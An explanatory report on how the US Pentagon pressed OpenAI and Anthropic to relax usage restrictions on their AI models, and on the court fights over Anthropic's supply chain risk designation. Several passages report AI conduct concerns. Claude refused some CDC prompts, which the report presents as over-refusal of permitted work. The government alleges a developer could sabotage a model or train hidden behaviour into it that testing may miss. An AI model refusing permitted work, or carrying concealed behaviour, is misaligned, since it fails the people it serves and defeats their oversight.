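# Government pressure on AI companies' safety commitments in the United States and Europe

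## What have AI companies promised, and how can a government move them?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Microsoft, publish rules for themselves and their customers. The rules cover what customers may not do with a model, what precautions the company will take before it builds a stronger one, and what it will tell the public about the dangers. The companies wrote most of these rules voluntarily and can usually change them.

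Governments want different things from AI companies. In 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) pressed Anthropic to give up limits on military use of its models. Meanwhile, the European Union was turning companies' voluntary safety practices into legal duties. To judge whether governments lead companies to relax their promises, we need to know what the companies promised, what counts as going back on a promise, and what evidence would link the change to a government.

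### Three kinds of safety commitment

A safety commitment is a published promise by an AI company that limits how it develops, releases or sells its models. The most familiar kind is the usage restriction, which bars customers from certain uses. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* prohibit anyone from using the company's services to develop, procure or use weapons. A usage restriction can also apply to a single customer. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published in February 2026, lists a ban on mass domestic surveillance as one of three "red lines" for its work with the Pentagon.

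A development commitment binds the company itself. Anthropic published the first large set of these in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a plan for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as "if-then", meaning that if a model passes a certain level of capability, the company must have stricter safeguards in place. For instance, if a model could help someone make biological weapons, the company must block dangerous requests with filters and better protect the model from theft. Anthropic activated these safeguards in May 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar documents, known as frontier safety frameworks.

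The remaining promises concern transparency or outside testing. Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead with them. Williams and Freund explain that outside experts must review a report only if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic judges that it has cut a significant amount from the public version. They conclude that the arrangement still rests largely on self-reporting.

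The power to change a company's usage restrictions usually belongs to a small group of its managers and policy staff. In a statement on national security, OpenAI (2024) wrote that its Product Policy and National Security teams lead the review of each proposed use. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lets the company tailor its restrictions for a government customer if, in its own judgment, the remaining safeguards are adequate. Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, and colleagues often asked her for feedback on military policy. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she gives her opinion that the leading companies keep these policies vague and change them often because that preserves "optionality" for their leaders.

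Development commitments get more oversight, at least at Anthropic. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and an outside party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in choosing directors, must approve a Risk Report when the case for going ahead rests partly on how little risk Anthropic would add to what already exists. This oversight covers how Anthropic applies the policy, but the policy itself is voluntary, so a government that wants different terms needs to persuade only the company.

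### The means a government has

A government can influence AI companies as a large customer. In 2020, five technology companies won a CIA contract reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars over its lifetime, according to The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023). A buyer that large can write what it wants into the terms of sale. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes documents in which the Defense Department sought a special version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". A company can also loosen a rule in the hope of future sales without being asked, which makes the government's influence hard to trace.

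Officials can apply harsher pressure by threatening to cancel a supplier's contracts or by shutting the supplier out. American procurement law allows them to do the latter formally through a supply chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which excludes it from defence work. The Pentagon used this designation in its dispute with Anthropic.

With very little effort, an official can publicly criticize a company by name and leave its customers, investors and staff to react. The criticism has no legal force, and people outside government can use public criticism to push the company the other way. Shoker counts public and employee opinion among the pressures on military policy, and Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that OpenAI deliberated for months over whether its employees would accept a military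 deployment.

Voluntary agreements lie between persuasion and law. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America’s Critical Software* (August 2023) announced that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would lend expertise and technology to a two-year contest to find and fix flaws in important software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the contest. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is also voluntary, but companies that sign it can show they meet legal duties by following it.

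Binding law leaves a company the least choice, particularly when it carries fines, as the EU's AI Act does. Williams and Freund note that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for that act and for two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. If a company deletes a promise from its own policy, it must still do what the law requires. The other means of government pressure can push a company towards stricter or looser rules, depending on who holds office and what they want.

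### What counts as relaxing a commitment

Companies tend to present changes to their policies as updates or clarifications, and some are. For an outsider to be able to check whether a company has relaxed a commitment, the definition of relaxing has to be based on the policy's text. A company relaxes a commitment when it removes a duty, makes the duty conditional, or replaces it with a goal. An outsider can check for this by comparing the old and new versions and looking for conduct that the old version prohibited or required and the new one does not.

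Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the RSP contains an example of each. The company removed its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind. It moved a demanding security standard, meant to stop states from stealing its models, into a list of recommendations that it will follow only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. It described its plans for future safety work as "public goals" rather than "hard commitments".

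Exceptions for chosen customers count as conditions on a company's commitments. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, from 2024, announced contractual exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, which the company's general policy still did not permit for other customers.

A relaxed promise still counts as relaxed if the company adds new ones, though the new promises may matter more in practice. Relaxing a promise also does not by itself make a company's models more dangerous. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic lowered none of the protections it already had. The definition misses cases where a company keeps its wording but stops enforcing it, because comparing texts cannot reveal the change.

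### Four questions about cause

When a company has relaxed a commitment and a government had an interest in the result, four questions help to decide how much of the change to attribute to that government.

1. Did the government ask for this change?
2. Did the change follow the demand?
3. Did the company have another reason that predates it?
4. Did companies under no such pressure change in the same way?

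To count as pressure on a promise, a government's request has to concern that promise. A general wish for better military software gives a company a reason to seek contracts, but it is much weaker evidence that officials wanted a particular rule gone. A company that acted before anyone asked was not responding to the state, but acting after a request proves little by itself, because companies often revise their policies. The case for government influence is also weaker if the company already had another reason to change, though a demand may still settle a decision that managers were already considering.

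Rivals that no official has approached are the nearest thing to a control group. If they made the same change as a pressured company at about the same time, something common to the industry, such as competition, is a likelier cause than government pressure. The comparison is weak, though, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and most of them sell to the same governments or would like to.

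The strongest evidence that government pressure changed a company's safety rules would therefore be a documented request followed soon after by the change, when the company had no earlier motive and its rivals kept their own rules. Few real cases will meet all four conditions. Officials can make requests in private, and companies choose which of their reasons to publish, so the lack of a record makes a demand less likely but doesn't rule it out.

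### OpenAI's ban on military use

OpenAI's January 2024 change to its military policy is a useful test case for these questions, because the wording changed on a known date and several news organisations questioned the company about it.

When Shoker joined OpenAI in 2021, the company prohibited all military use. By early 2023 American officials were talking openly about using its technology anyway. That March, Phillip Chudoba of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the military and spy agencies, told a conference that he expected tools like ChatGPT to help predict things human analysts had missed. The day before, Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, had praised the potential of such models at another event. The Intercept asked OpenAI how it would enforce its ban in a case like Chudoba's. A spokesperson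 replied with a link to the policy and declined to comment further.

Microsoft also offered the Pentagon a way to use OpenAI's models without contracting with OpenAI. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* reported that in June 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was preparing to offer the models to government customers through its own cloud service, and that a Defense Department research office planned to experiment with them. Microsoft later told The Intercept that its own usage policies, not OpenAI's, would govern any Pentagon use under a Microsoft contract (*Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military*, 2024). The ban was still in place when OpenAI joined the DARPA contest in August 2023 and when both companies gave presentations at a Defense Department training seminar in Los Angeles that October.

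On 10 January 2024 OpenAI rewrote its usage policies. The old text had forbidden activity with a high risk of physical harm and named "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new text prohibited users from harming themselves or others and kept a ban on developing or using weapons, but omitted the words "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the omission two days later. OpenAI's changelog, which survives in a copy of its *Usage policies* (2025), describes the changes only as making the policies clearer and adding guidance for particular services.

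By the definition above, OpenAI relaxed a commitment, because it began to allow military work that involved no weapons and no direct harm, which it had previously banned. It is less clear what else the change allowed. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, declined to tell The Intercept whether the general ban on harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the narrower wording allowed OpenAI to support military operations as long as nobody was developing a weapon in the strict sense.

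The public record shows plenty of government interest but no demand that OpenAI drop the ban. The Washington Times (2024) and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) both covered the change within a week, and neither they nor The Intercept described such a request from the Pentagon. Some officials were in no hurry. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, had said in November that most commercial AI systems were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles. The Pentagon also had less need to ask because Microsoft was selling the same models under its own rules. By 2026, however, the Pentagon was asking OpenAI for "all lawful uses", Albergotti reported, a term that would stop the company from imposing any restrictions of its own.

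No demand for the change is known, so the timing only links it to the government's interest and to the DARPA contest, which OpenAI had joined five months earlier. Felix first attributed the change to readability, saying OpenAI wanted universal principles that were easy to remember now that ordinary users could build their own versions of ChatGPT. In a later email he added that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, and he cited DARPA. OpenAI told The Washington Times that it had not been clear whether the old ban on "military" uses would have allowed such projects. Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, said much the same to Bloomberg at Davos and also mentioned early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans.

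These explanations account for a change, but not one this broad. A written exception for defensive cybersecurity would have covered the DARPA contest. OpenAI instead deleted the whole phrase, which fits the simpler motive of wanting to sell to a very large customer. Microsoft had already earned tens of billions of dollars from defence and intelligence work. OpenAI said in April 2024 that it had sold nothing to the Defense Department, so it does not seem to have changed the rule to close a specific deal. By October, however, it was making a broader effort to win such business, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024).

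Other companies offer only a rough comparison with OpenAI. Anthropic, which had joined the same DARPA contest, also made room for government work in 2024, but more narrowly, through the exceptions for intelligence analysis. Microsoft had no comparable ban to relax. Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects* placed OpenAI's decision within a wider softening in Silicon Valley towards the Pentagon, some years after Google employees had walked out over Project Maven, a military AI programme. This suggests a cause that OpenAI shared with its industry. But the Pentagon was courting these companies too, so none of them shows what OpenAI would have done if the Pentagon had shown no interest.

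The evidence supports the claim that the government influenced OpenAI through buying power and cooperation, which OpenAI has partly acknowledged, but not that it demanded the change. It is still unknown who at OpenAI made the decision, whether the company ever enforced the old ban against a military user, and what officials said to it in private. Shoker describes the new language as light on specifics and mentions no request from the Pentagon, but she relies only on public reporting, so the omission is weak evidence that there was none. The Pentagon's later wish for a model that rarely refuses became public only because The Intercept sued for the records, and a request made in 2023 could also have gone unreported.

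## What did the Pentagon demand of Anthropic, and what did the company concede?

The Pentagon's demand of Anthropic is on the public record because the company sued in March 2026 and the government had to file the emails and memoranda behind its decisions. By contrast, no known document shows the Pentagon asking OpenAI to drop its military ban. The most detailed account of the Anthropic case is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. Many of its facts come from declarations that Anthropic filed and the government did not contest. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, gives the company's account of the same events.

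### The contract and its terms

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security customers and offered through other contractors' platforms. Anthropic trained them to work with classified material, which its commercial models may refuse to handle. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and Claude became the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

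The Pentagon always used Claude under different rules from the public. The contractors that supplied Claude to the military agreed to a government-specific addendum to Anthropic's usage policy. The district court found that by January 2026 these terms permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means using weapons that can kill without a human decision.

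Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms. Once the Pentagon had installed Claude, Anthropic could not see what the military typed into it or shut it down. Claude Gov included a monitoring tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from someone involved.

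### The demand for "all lawful uses"

According to Anthropic, the two sides began negotiating in September 2025 over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new platform for giving staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and accept a clause that would let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic says this was the first time the Pentagon had insisted on such a term.

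With the law as the only limit, the contract would have allowed any use the law did not prohibit. This mattered most for surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a section of his AI strategy memorandum headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured", as the district court quotes it. The Pentagon had made its demand of Anthropic about four months earlier, so its negotiators were not simply applying an existing rule. But the memorandum covered every AI supplier, which counts against the idea that the Pentagon invented the clause to single out Anthropic. It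 also left the negotiators less room to make an exception.

Amodei negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Between 4 December and 4 March they exchanged draft contract language and polite emails. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon's "principle of all lawful use cases", and Amodei wrote that his proposals came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the military's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

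Both sides also argued their case in public. In a long essay in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against democracies abusing AI, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei in Washington on 24 February, the same week Anthropic published its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government has not disputed her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

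Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private companies to fill orders it considers essential to national defence. The Pentagon could try to use that law to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

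The two threats contradict each other, since one implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to buy from and the other that it is too important to do without. Both still put pressure on the company to comply, because either one would have made refusal damaging. The Pentagon went ahead with the designation.

Amodei answered publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose its suppliers, and he said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the demand.

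President Trump responded on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He wrote that the company would face "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity" with the company, but required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

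The order also affected agencies outside defence. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude that day. Over the following week, the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP".

The formal paperwork came after the announcements. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March setting out the risk, and Hegseth signed the determinations on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic says it received notice later that day of two designations under separate laws. The first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from national security systems. Hegseth used the second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, to exclude Anthropic from a wider range of Pentagon contracts and subcontracts.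 A designation under the second law can also start a process that removes a supplier from the whole federal government. Anthropic says it knows of no earlier use of that section against any company.

In an April order that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), three appeals judges said Anthropic's refusal prompted the § 4713 determination. Judge Lin later concluded that the government was punishing the company for its public criticism. Both readings matter legally, but in both the dispute began with a request that Anthropic relax specific restrictions.

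### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

The district court found that Anthropic "agreed to eliminate most restrictions" but kept two, the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In its own brief, Anthropic describes itself as willing to modify its restrictions subject to "two explicit conditions", the same two bans. Both accounts suggest that every other restriction was open to negotiation.

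Neither the court's statement of facts nor Anthropic's lists the restrictions the company agreed to drop. Such a list would be the most direct evidence that Anthropic relaxed its rules under pressure, and without it we can reconstruct only part of what was dropped. The exceptions Anthropic announced in 2024 covered foreign intelligence analysis. The January 2026 terms also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, so Anthropic had loosened its rules for the military by then. The court doesn't say when this happened, and it may have been before the Pentagon's demand.

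In a CNBC interview on 20 November 2026, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that Anthropic's terms also forbid "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". Neither is one of the two bans that Anthropic says it insisted on. Michael was most likely describing the existing terms, which Anthropic had offered to change in a deal that the two sides never signed. If so, the company had been ready to let the military use Claude to help develop weapons and manage battles, as long as the weapons did not kill autonomously. This inference relies on a repost of a television interview in which Michael was speaking as Anthropic's opponent.

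No deal followed, and there is no sign that the new terms ever took effect, so the concession shows only what Anthropic was prepared to allow under pressure. It is still much stronger evidence of government influence than anything in OpenAI's case, because the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove specific restrictions and the company then agreed to remove most of them. Anthropic may also have wanted to keep a large customer, but that customer was the same government body that was applying the pressure.

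Anthropic gave different reasons for keeping the two bans. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where an error could kill American service members or civilians. A better model could in principle remove that objection. It objected to mass surveillance because, it said, the law had not kept up with what AI can do with large amounts of information about Americans. A more capable model would make that problem worse. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", so it might keep both bans even if the practical objections went away.

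There is some evidence that Anthropic was willing to allow exceptions even to its red lines. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of them. Judge Lin treated this as an offer to permit exceptions. Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in approving military decisions. If Michael's account is right, the offer backfired, because the Pentagon objected to a commander having to phone a supplier during an operation.

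### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael's memorandum of 2 March presented the dispute as a matter of risk. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, and used the negotiations for publicity. He added that, during active operations, Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude that the existing contract allowed.

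The practical argument is that a commander who plans an operation around a tool needs to know it will work when the operation starts. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology reserving control over lawful military uses. Michael extended the point to contractors in his CNBC interview. Companies that build weapons are a large part of the Pentagon's supply chain, so a model they cannot use for weapons development leaves a gap in it.

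Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which Anthropic's terms had obstructed an operation. The Pentagon's counterexample comes from Michael's memorandum, which says an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a software contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Michael did not identify any attempt to stop that use, and Amodei confirmed before the designation that the company had no objection to it. The episode shows no actual interference, but it could still worry a commander, who would not know in advance whether the next such question would lead to interference.

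The government also pointed to cases where Claude had refused tasks. In the California case, its lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the civilian public health agency. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit also cited past refusals when it upheld the § 4713 designation, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), although Anthropic had resolved those too.

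The refusals are weak evidence about the usage restrictions. A model refuses because of how its developer trained it, whereas a usage restriction is a promise the customer makes. An "all lawful uses" clause would have allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for more things, but it would not by itself have made Claude less likely to refuse them.

In his most serious charge, Michael wrote that Anthropic might sabotage Claude by disabling it or changing its behaviour in the middle of a war. But the evidence in California showed that an installed model does not change on its own, that Anthropic cannot access it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model, but still claimed that the company might secretly alter a new version before delivery.

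That version of the sabotage argument is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic trains every model it supplies and testing may not reveal every hidden behaviour. But the same is true of every AI developer, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining objection was distrust of Anthropic itself. The sabotage argument also fits poorly with the ultimatum. If Anthropic might secretly tamper with its models whatever its contract allowed, a new clause would not have made the Pentagon any safer.

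Michael later argued more modestly that the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", whatever its dispute with Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A department with several suppliers can do without one that restricts a use it wants. This is a good reason to buy from more companies, but it does not require any of them to drop its restrictions.

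### The phase-out

Replacing Claude took longer than Hegseth had planned. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts. Two weeks later Military Times reported that some military users were delaying the removal, and that others were preparing to go back to Claude because they expected the dispute to end. One official said staff were using Microsoft Excel for some of the data searches Claude had done. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

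The hardest system to change was Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting. Palantir had used Anthropic's coding tool to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows. The military also used Claude in the war against Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked the day after Hegseth's announcement.

Meanwhile, other parts of the government were taking up Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company announced it in April, and Amodei discussed working together on it with senior White House officials. The district court cited press reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

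On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other companies' models, and that the Maven work had moved "months ago". He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. In March a contractor had told Military Times that Claude was "the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers.

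The Pentagon declared the phase-out complete on 5 October. An official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to the BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. A spokesperson confirmed this to MeriTalk, in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including for intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran. Some said Claude had been embedded in Maven.

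These sources cast doubt on Michael's claim that Maven had moved months earlier. They do not show that the October statement was false, since the Pentagon could have stopped in the intervening days. Michael's answer in November was narrower than the official one. When CNBC asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he ruled out only "war activities", supply chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses to allow, according to Freedom Bunker. His answer did not exclude other uses, such as cyber defence.

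If the October date is right, the Pentagon took just over seven months to stop using Claude. During that time it kept using Claude in a war, though it had formally declared the product a danger to national security. By the end of that period, a California court had struck down one designation and the D.C. Circuit had upheld the other. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November.

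### What refusing cost Anthropic

The Pentagon cancelled its agreement with Anthropic, which was worth up to $200 million over two years. This is the company's clearest loss, though it lost less than the full amount if the Pentagon had already paid for some of the work.

Anthropic told the California court it estimated that it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients if all the measures stood. It estimated the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, had switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

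Anthropic made these forecasts while asking a judge for protection, which gave it a reason to emphasise the harm. The forecasts also assumed that the whole ban would stay in force, but on 26 March Judge Lin suspended the § 3252 designation and the government-wide order. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war. In November the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, reported Anthropic's claim that the exclusion had cost it billions of dollars in missed business, an amount no court has confirmed.

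Investors do not seem to have thought the exclusion would cripple Anthropic. The company raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, and its shares closed the first day 17 per cent above the offer price. It might have been worth more without the dispute, but it clearly survived losing the Pentagon as a customer.

Other suppliers could not have known in March how well Anthropic would fare. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members had already seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen. They feared the government could treat them the same way, without any findings or process.

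## May a government punish a supplier for refusing?

Two courts have reached different answers on whether those contractors were right to worry. In August 2026 Judge Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic illegally. Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude the company from its supply chain. Both courts accept that the Pentagon may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes. They disagree about what else it may do to such a company, and about whether it acted in response to Anthropic's refusal or its speech.

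### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Congress wrote the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010, when it feared that the global trade in information technology had left military networks open to attack. The law defined a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it, or otherwise subvert it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying the law named foreign intelligence services and terrorists as the threats.

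To exclude a supplier under § 3252, the defense secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that such an exclusion does not extend to other agencies or to a contractor's unrelated business.

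The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which includes 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Its definition also covers sabotage and malicious functions, but it applies to "any person" rather than only an adversary, and it adds the word "manipulate". Only the D.C. Circuit can hear an excluded company's challenge, and the company has 60 days to ask for review, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

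Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. Lin could review the § 3252 designation, Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's announcement on X. The D.C. Circuit could review only the § 4713 exclusion, which partly explains why the results differed.

### The California rulings

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which suspended the measures challenged in her court while the case continued. The Pentagon remained free to stop using Claude and move to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. The two sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

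On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment (a final decision without a trial) on most of its claims. She held that § 3252 applies to covert acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She wrote that asking probing questions or insisting stubbornly on contract terms does not make a supplier a potential adversary of the United States. If the secretary could exclude any company he found too difficult to trust, the requirement that an exclusion be necessary would have no effect.

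The Pentagon also skipped steps that the law requires. Hegseth declared that no milder measure was available, but his letters to Congress did not discuss any, and Lin found no sign that anyone had looked for one. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic, and dated it one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. Lin concluded that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext.

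The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" between military contractors and Anthropic had no legal basis. They asked Lin to assume that he had not meant it literally. She refused, because he had never withdrawn it and a contractor reading his post would have had good reason to obey.

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Before officials label a company a security risk and bar it from contracts, they must normally tell it why and let it answer. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, in a case where a company called Hesai challenged its listing as a "Chinese military company". An emergency can justify acting first, but Lin saw none here. Given a chance to respond, Anthropic could have immediately answered Michael's main fear by explaining that it could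 not disable an installed model.

Anthropic lost its claim that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his authority. Her ruling against the agencies that carried out the order was based on its motive and the lack of notice, so future courts may still have to decide whether a president could issue a similar order for a better reason and with a fairer procedure.

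### How the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate"

On 8 April, Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao of the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request to suspend the § 4713 exclusion during the litigation. They wrote that the "equitable balance" favoured the government, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported, and they expedited the case. Such an order weighs the harm each side would suffer in the meantime and is a poor guide to the final result. At the hearing on 19 May, Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*.

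Katsas wrote the majority opinion of 25 September, and Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion at length, sets out the reasoning. Under § 4713, a supply chain risk exists if any person may manipulate a product's design or operation to deny its function. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority held that this is manipulation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the majority called the prospect of Anthropic engaging in such manipulation a "certainty".

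Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The wording of the law gives him some support, because Congress replaced "adversary" with "any person", and in the list of forbidden acts "maliciously" qualifies only the introduction of unwanted functions. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252, so the rulings are compatible on the meaning of the two statutes.

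Anthropic told the court, as it had told Lin, that it has no back door into an installed model. The majority answered that the Pentagon will need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one through training. Lin had considered the risk from new versions and found that it was not an emergency, because the Pentagon decides when to install each one.

The majority also recounted that the Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about an operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic itself put on the record, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the company had raised concerns with Palantir. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, but the majority decided that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its fears.

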